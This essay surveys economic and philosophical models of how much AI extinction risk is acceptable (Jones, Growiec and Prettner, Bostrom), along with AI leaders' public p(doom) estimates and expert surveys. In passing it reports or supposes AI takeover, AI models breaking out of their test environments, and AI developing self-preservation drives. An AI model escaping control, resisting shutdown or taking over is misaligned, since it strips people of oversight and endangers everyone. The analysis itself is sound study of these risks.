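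If utility is unbounded, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. With a curvature of 2, utility has a ceiling, and the planner would accept a risk of 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and only 7.1 percent for infinite wealth. People would approach the ceiling anyway through ordinary growth, so the singularity would mostly bring those gains forward.

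Estimates of the curvature of people's utility often fall around 1.5, a value Jones's tables skip. At that value, his formula gives a maximum acceptable extinction risk of about 10 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth. That is too high for the planner to look cautious, but well below the one-in-three figure that people tend to quote from the paper.

### The exception: longer lives

Jones then supposes that the AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The limits change completely:

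| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way. Jones describes extinction risk and reductions in mortality as being "in the same units" because both change how many years people live.

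The planner in this model gives each future year 2 percent less weight than the one before. Half of that comes from discounting and half from the chance that a person has died in the meantime, so halving mortality cuts the rate to 1.5 percent. A steady stream of good years is worth its yearly value divided by this rate, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, for longer life alone. Growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points.

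This result is the best economic case a builder has for accepting a large risk on everyone's behalf, since it holds even for a cautious planner and does not depend on anyone getting rich. But it assumes that mortality would stay at 1 percent permanently without the AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve mortality anyway, some of the 25 points disappear. It also assumes that the planner must adopt the AI now or never. If waiting could make the AI safer, the planner would be comparing longer lives soon with longer lives later. Nick Bostrom takes up that question in his work on when to build superintelligence.

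### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use a planner but arrive at a far smaller number. They first break p(doom) into four uncertain steps: whether someone builds transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people; whether that AI takes over the main decisions; whether its goals match human flourishing; and, if they match at first, whether the AI is corrigible, meaning that people could correct its goals if they turned out to be wrong. If each step has an even chance of going either way, p(doom) is 19 percent.

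In their account, explosive growth requires an AI takeover because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner therefore cannot pursue that growth without accepting the danger a takeover brings.

The preferred case has a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent, and an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. When the extinction risk comes all at once at the takeover, the planner goes ahead only if it is below 0.28 percent. When extinction is certain but delayed, the planner goes ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never goes ahead. The limit for the one-off risk rises to 45 percent on the logarithmic curve and falls to about one in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

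This planner is much stricter than Jones's partly because of curvature, but also because the two papers value life very differently. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption, the observed figure. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level, and the figures in their tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times what a person consumes in it. Using Jones's factor of six in their calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

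The 0.28 percent figure rests on a value of life that nobody has observed, so it is weak evidence that ordinary preferences would rule out a 1 percent risk. The 16 percent figure isn't necessarily right either, because people may well value humanity's survival more than their own pay for risky work suggests.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

In these models the planner can accept or reject the risk but cannot reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones instead assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. He adds that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its economic output in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those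 at risk.

His baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today, and giving some weight to people not yet born nearly doubles the best level of spending.

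All of these inputs are guesses, so Jones drew 10 million random combinations of them. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. In about a third of the draws it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In 65 percent it was at least 1 percent of output, which Gilson (2026), reporting an interview with Jones, puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also find that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future. Even with logarithmic utility and an AI that brings 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

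The two Jones papers together suggest that a planner with a curvature of 2 might accept a 4 percent risk and still think it worth spending a large part of the economy to reduce that risk by one percentage point. A company that accepted the risk without the spending would be following only one of the two papers.

Governments do not behave like this planner either. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's figures with spending on asteroid defence, which also protects everyone at once. She estimates, on a generous count, that the United States has spent about $3 billion on it and has roughly halved the danger. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would use. One explanation is that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Another, which Chevalier thinks especially likely to matter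 for AI, is that voters struggle to judge small and uncertain probabilities. Indifference seems an unlikely reason, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey said NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all.

### What the planner implies about builders

Jones's planner spreads the growth equally and counts every life, but the number of lives doesn't affect when the planner stops, because everyone gains and loses in the same proportion. A selfish person with average consumption who received the same growth as everyone else would stop at the same point. Builders and the public prefer different stopping points when their shares of the gains differ.

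Under the stopping rule, at a yearly risk of 1 percent, an average American should want the AI switched on only if their own consumption would grow by more than 6 percent a year. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year but most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, and a typical worker's consumption grew by 5 percent, the worker would refuse to switch the AI on. This holds whatever the curvature of the utility function. The 4 percent or 33 percent risk that the planner would accept is therefore too high for anyone who expects a small share of the gains.

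A larger share pushes the other way, but its strength depends on the ceiling. Take an AI company employee who now consumes the average amount and whose consumption would grow by 20 percent a year instead of 10:

| Curvature | Accepts with 10% growth | Accepts with 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years, 33% total risk | 70 years, 50% total risk |
| 2 | 4.5 years, 4.4% total risk | 5.5 years, 5.3% total risk |

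Someone already rich needs an even bigger share. If growth were the same for everyone, a person with a curvature of 2 who consumes more than about $63,000 a year would not want to start. For the founder who consumes $4 million, consumption would have to grow about a thousandfold every year to justify a 1 percent yearly risk. With the logarithmic curve, which has no upper limit, he needs growth of only 10.6 percent.

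A company, though, may have no ceiling on the risk it accepts, even if its owners do. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* face almost the same choice of when to stop as Jones's planner. A firm without rivals keeps going until the yearly risk exceeds the yearly growth in its profits, which amounts to valuing a year of life at one year's consumption instead of six. If profits and consumption both grow by 10 percent a year, the firm will carry on at a yearly risk of up to 10 percent, whereas the average American would not start if the risk were above 1.7 percent. This sixfold difference follows from maximising expected profit and doesn't require unusual greed. Executives who also want to stay alive would presumably be more careful.

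Builders may also have less curved utility functions than other people, as Jones has suggested. Growiec and Prettner write that the public appearances and life stories of people such as AI chief executives suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. They suggest using the logarithmic curve to represent a world in which such people decide for everyone. In their model, this raises the limit on acceptable risk to 45 percent, compared with 0.28 percent for the ordinary planner. But Growiec and Prettner assume that executives have this low aversion and did not measure anybody's curvature.

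### Objections to the parameters

Jones himself gives a reason to doubt the growth figures. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only once AI has automated nearly all the "weak links" in production, the tasks that hold back the rest. The gains would therefore come later, but the dangers may come sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. If a 1 percent yearly risk came with 5 percent growth, the planner in his original model would never start using AI.

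The first model also assumes no economic growth without AI. Houlden, in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from 31 to 14 percent. Houlden also lets the planner wait six months for safety research, which cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most of his cases, waiting does slightly more harm than good because it delays the growth from AI. Waiting is better when the curvature of utility is low and either the planner cares a lot about later years or the research achieves the larger risk reduction.

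A planner who discounts the future much less accepts less extinction risk in exchange for infinite wealth, but accepts more if AI also halves mortality. At a curvature of 2, the limit for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With halved mortality, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the effective discount rate is then close to zero and the planner values the future with AI about eleven times as much as the one without it.

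The acceptable risk depends nearly as much on how the planner values population size. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and brings infinite consumption. If each additional person adds as much value as the last, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. If additional people count for progressively less, it can be 36 percent or as little as 8. harsimony also notes that a society might face such a choice several times. One that accepted a 30 percent risk at each of three successive generations of AI would have a 34 percent chance of surviving all three.

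Finally, all these planners treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and says this could justify lower limits. Growiec and Prettner give a possible evolutionary reason: a group can recover from individual deaths by having children, but not from losing everyone at once. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest the opposite preference, though they may reflect government budgeting more than what people value.

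### Whose society, and who decides

These models calibrate their planner to the average American, but extinction would kill everyone. With a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives life a value of zero for someone who consumes about $5,700 a year, and a negative value for anyone poorer. Billions of people live on less than that and do not think they would be better off dead. The formula is reasonable for Americans near the average, but applying it to the whole world requires a different estimate of what life is worth to the poor.

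Jones extends his argument about rich and poor people to countries, and expects that poor ones might accept more AI risk. If he is right, there may be no single level of acceptable risk for the world, and a limit that suits Americans could seem needlessly strict elsewhere. But the danger would cross borders, so the most risk-tolerant country with the necessary technology could set the risk for all the others. Chevalier expects that countries might also let others pay for safety research, as most do with asteroids, or even increase the risk themselves when a rival holds back.

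AI companies are no closer to a joint decision. Even the common rule that Gan modelled maximises the labs' combined payoff without counting the public's losses. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In Gan's model such an accord could reduce the danger through better safety work, but it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

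## The hope of a much longer life

Jones's planner would accept a far larger risk of extinction for an AI that also halved mortality, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they count only what happens to themselves and one another. He concludes that they should want it fairly soon, even at a chance of extinction that most people would call reckless.

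The paper surprised readers who knew his earlier work, which treated preventing extinction as humanity's main moral priority because so many people could live in the future. This time he takes a person-affecting view and gives those future people no weight.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, as critics often do, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a few decades.

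He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up to near-certain death after some months. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but could bring many more years in better health. A sensible patient might accept it, or might wait for a better surgeon if one is likely to arrive soon enough.

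Superintelligence would do what the surgery does by speeding up medicine until it could cure every disease and return old people to youthful health. Bostrom considers this realistic but doesn't estimate its probability, and his largest numbers depend on it.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of extinction, p, satisfies:

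```
(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40
p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%
```

This is the founder's break-even formula with years of life in place of utility. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom told a reader that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this model, since it shows only that life expectancy rises up to that level of risk. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-second century as highly as next year. Discounting future years at 3 percent, the middle rate Bostrom uses later, lowers the limit from 97 to 44 percent, and an endless life would raise it only to 45 percent. With 20 extra years of life, the benefit that one Australian survey offered the public, the limit falls to 15 percent.

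### Waiting for a safer launch

The second model allows a delay, during which safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (2.5 percent), m1 the rate afterwards (0.07 percent), and r the rate at which research shrinks the risk, then life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when:

```
risk of extinction = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)
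```

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would then remove about two percentage points of risk. Waiting that year would kill 2.5 percent of people, but about a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss is also about two percentage points.

Faster research justifies waiting for a much lower risk. If research halves the risk every year, developers should wait to launch until the risk is about 3 percent. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, launching is worthwhile at a risk of 69 percent, because people alive today would die before the risk fell much further. Long waits therefore make sense only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate.

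Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The table shows the best delay when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
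| Also a life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Also a diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 18–21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but hardly reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. A better life after success shortens the wait because people lose more by postponing it. In every version, someone facing an initial risk of 5 percent or less launches at once, and someone who waits for years still launches at a risk of 15 to 25 percent.

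The last row allows for people who value their hundredth extra year less than their first. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He sets the curvature, which measures how quickly extra years lose value, at 0.26. That is a typical estimate from health economics and far below the values of 1 to 2 that economists use for money. Ignoring discounting, a person with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. If most people would refuse that too, the curvature is too low and the launch dates in the table are too early. The estimate also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it may not hold for lives of 1,400 years.

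### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a bad outcome and more to gain from a good one. The old and sick may also die before a launch becomes safer.

The main exception is a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", on which a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. The young would then be worse off than the old, since a failed launch could deprive them of the full life that the old have already had, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people see little value in extreme old age because they associate it with frailty and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of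 hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom concludes that the best plan in most cases is to develop the dangerous system quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. In his model, safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study and test it. He assumes they cut the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the next year, after which progress slows to a few percent a year.

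Suppose the capability is five years away, research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. If the five years can't be shortened, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If developers can speed up, the best plan is to build the system immediately and study it for about four years. The launch then comes about two years sooner, but the risk at launch is about 20 percent instead of 15 at Bostrom's assumed rates.

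The short pauses follow largely from those assumed rates, which he does not derive from evidence. Many of the best pauses in his results last either 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. If safety research on a finished system took longer to produce results, the best pause would be longer too.

The plan also needs somebody who is able to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he admits that nobody clearly leads now and that any lead amounts to a few months. That might cover the shortest pause but not a four-year one. If companies hurried and then found that their rivals would not wait, they would have hurried without the pause he recommends.

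### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom lists many of the gaps in his analysis. He leaves future generations for later work, along with considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of superintelligence and a badly run pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

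His models also count only deaths. If an AI took permanent control but left people alive, they would treat that as survival, though it would be a catastrophe in the usual sense. He says that counting it this way could raise the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence to as much as 100 percent under his assumptions. One critic replied that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a few powerful people using an obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently.

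Bostrom also considers medicine that defeats ageing without superintelligence, and finds that it would justify longer waits. For a system that already exists and carries a 50 percent risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary medicine cut mortality as far as superintelligence could. It would grow to about 15 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3. But he never estimates how likely such medicine is, as several readers complained. That probability matters a great deal, because people with a good chance of living much longer anyway have less reason to accept the risk of superintelligence.

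### Children, the world and a say in the decision

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the lack of public consent. He argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on this shockingly elitist. He also doubts that the models describe what people want. He predicts that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would not say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question was mad. He offers no survey evidence for this prediction.

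Readers made related objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and may even want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison put a planner in charge of the decision and ignored the patient's wishes. He also expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed, without its limits. A 2026 post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, reproduces the abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison and mentions the person-affecting stance only afterwards.

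Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it was worth working out because it might be part of a sound view. He agreed that caring about children favours a later launch, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. On consent, he said that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but a patient who chooses surgery puts nobody else at risk, whereas a company that launches superintelligence puts at risk people who may have refused.

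Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If humanity may gamble without limit on making the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then of course it should gamble. He said earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments do not weigh them equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

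The evidence on this point is mixed. One of Bostrom's defenders cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. But even modest concern for later generations changes the best launch date. Another reader reran the simple timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and research that cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away.

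| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 81% | 94% |
| Chance that a person alive today reaches the long life | 80% | 71% |

Nearly a quarter of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the longer wait, but many people might still think the wait worthwhile.

### Do builders stand to gain more years than anyone else?

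Most of the money from a successful AI company goes to its owners and staff, but a cure for ageing could go to everyone. The hope of a longer life would therefore lead the founder and the nurse to accept different levels of risk only if they differ in how long they have left to live, how soon they would get the treatment, how likely they think it is, or how much they want it.

In the simple timing model, the risk a person should accept depends heavily on age. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent, while someone with 10 years left should launch at 48 percent. But the best-known AI leaders are mostly in their forties and fifties, and a rich man in his early forties has about 40 years left, the same as Bostrom's average person. Seriously ill people also have more reason to hurry than a healthy founder does. On this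 reasoning, many members of the public should be less cautious than the people building AI.

Early access could have the opposite effect. If a founder receives the treatment as soon as superintelligence succeeds and a nurse in a poorer country gets it 20 years later, then with future years discounted at 3 percent, the founder should accept a risk of up to 44 percent for the longer life alone, and the nurse only 21 percent. The nurse's limit is lower because she might die before her turn came, and because her extra years are further off and so more heavily discounted. Several LessWrong readers doubted that everyone would get the treatment at all. Bostrom acknowledges that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he leaves such differences out of his models.

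People's beliefs about whether AI can greatly extend life may matter more than their access to its benefits. Someone who thinks a successful AI has a 90 percent chance of delivering a 1,400-year life should accept a risk of up to 42 percent, again at the 3 percent discount rate, while someone who gives it a 10 percent chance should accept up to about 7 percent. People who work on AI probably have higher hopes for it than the public does, so the two groups could accept very different risks because they disagree about the facts, even if their risk tolerance is the same.

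### What leaders have said and funded

AI leaders talk about curing disease. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade.

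These statements describe benefits for everyone and do not show how much either man wants a longer life for himself.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, a startup that aims to add ten healthy years to human life, *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023. In 2018 the magazine reported that he was one of the people who had paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains so that their contents could one day be uploaded to a computer. The Retro investment could also make him richer, but the deposit is harder to explain without an interest in outliving his body.

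Neither project needs superintelligence, though. If Retro succeeded, Altman would have more time to wait for a safer AI, and Bostrom's models would favour a later launch. Some LessWrong readers similarly argued that someone who cared only about survival could first try cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, since it endangers nobody else. Bostrom replied that existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up and the social obstacles are formidable.

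### Whether the public wants to live much longer

Many people do not share the wish. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said they would not want the treatments and 38 percent said they would, although about two-thirds thought that most other people would. The typical respondent wanted to live to 90.

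These answers may reflect a fear of decades of frailty, which is Bostrom's explanation for the "full cup" view. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, a 2016 survey by Donner and colleagues, found more enthusiasm, especially when the question guaranteed good health. The public's wish for a longer life therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of life the question describes, and Bostrom's models assume the most attractive kind.

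A difference in how much people want a longer life would be a real difference in risk tolerance. Someone who wants to live to 90 gains little from a life of 1,400 years and should accept little risk for it, even if the treatment is certain to work. Someone who dreads death and wants no limit on their life could reasonably accept far more. To learn whether the second kind of person is more common among AI developers than among the public, researchers would have to ask developers Pew's question too.

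## The odds that AI leaders give in public

Journalists have often asked the people who build AI how likely it is to end in catastrophe, but nobody seems to have asked them Pew's question about longer lives. Their estimates of catastrophe range from close to zero to 25 percent and higher, and few of them have the same event in mind.

### The heads of the companies

Amodei has given a number more often than any other chief executive. Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* traces it to a podcast in October 2023, when he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The estimate covered models that go wrong by themselves, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes between them, and a society that cannot cope. In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things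 go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported. In June 2026 he again gave 10 to 25 percent, this time for the collapse of civilisation, according to a transcript site's summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Amodei's range has hardly moved in almost three years, although AI has changed enormously. Better safety work may have offset the growing danger, or the range may reflect a general attitude more than a calculation. His view of what to do about the danger has changed a great deal. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term and that slowing down was the last thing anyone should want. In September 2026 he told CBS News that "we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

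Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave no number on a podcast in 2025 but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he was still optimistic because he thought people would rally to prevent a catastrophe as the danger grew. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has said that the risk is not zero. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, gave the same answer about human extinction in August 2026 and said, "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out ...*).

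Altman's public tone has changed the most. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Later that year he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, the only risk he named was changes to employment. Lovely thinks he played down extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. In July 2026 Altman said AI probably won't kill everyone but declined to give a probability, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

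Some technology leaders have described the danger as near zero, usually without giving a number. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it will not decide to kill us. Lovely's collection includes several similar views. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, told a reporter in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as people, although a few months earlier he had said runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. All these remarks were made years ago, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments, so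 the speakers may think differently now.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030 or so.

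paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post written five days later, goes through the rest of the thread. Coxon claimed that executives choose words for the press that "sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but go ahead because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought that a remedy might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

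People had resigned with such warnings before. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had taken second place to products, drew about 6 million views. Coxon drew 169 million in five days, which paddo attributes to the replies, in which people still inside the companies agreed this time.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior AI developers were, the more worried they tended to be (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Jakub Pachocki,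 OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution".

Outside the companies, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His change of mind suggests that at least some of these estimates respond to events.

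Officials in Washington were divided. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. He had also worked at Anthropic for only about four months by his own account, or six weeks according to critics. The preparation shows that Coxon wanted attention, but it does not weaken what Hubinger and the others said, since they still worked for the companies he accused.

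*Could AI kill humans?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. paddo concludes that the two men disagreed only about who should be in charge, not about the danger, but they may also disagree about whether Anthropic's actions lower the chance of catastrophe more than they raise it, as Amodei says they do. Someone who accepted Amodei's 25 percent estimate but rejected that claim would have good reason to resign, however much risk they were willing to tolerate.

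In November, Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much higher figure at a public event hosted by Hinton. He said there was "maybe" a "20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught in the damage. He thought the odds of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why anyone who believes this isn't ripping the wires out of the walls. Christiano had said he was joining OpenAI to reduce the risk, and someone with a very low tolerance for risk could join for that reason if he thought he would succeed.

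### Surveys of researchers

Executives and safety specialists are few, and many of them chose their jobs because they already thought superintelligence was possible. Larger surveys find lower typical estimates, and the answers vary widely. In 2023 AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The median answer was 5 percent, the same as a year earlier, and the mean was 14 to 16 percent, depending on the question.

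A minority with very high estimates can pull the mean well above the median. If nine researchers say 5 percent and a tenth says 99 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 14 percent. The actual answers were less lopsided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. The survey is now dated, since the respondents were judging the systems of 2023.

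Field surveyed 111 researchers to find out why they disagree about AI risk, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

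The least worried researchers were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources. Field suggests that explaining such ideas would help persuade sceptics. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which could also explain the link. Only about a tenth of the researchers he invited replied, and his sample included about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme.

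The figures from a panel of 272 experts in late 2025 look far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the others' answers and then revise their own. The panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. It put the chance above 5 percent for all 24 even with cheap and practical precautions.

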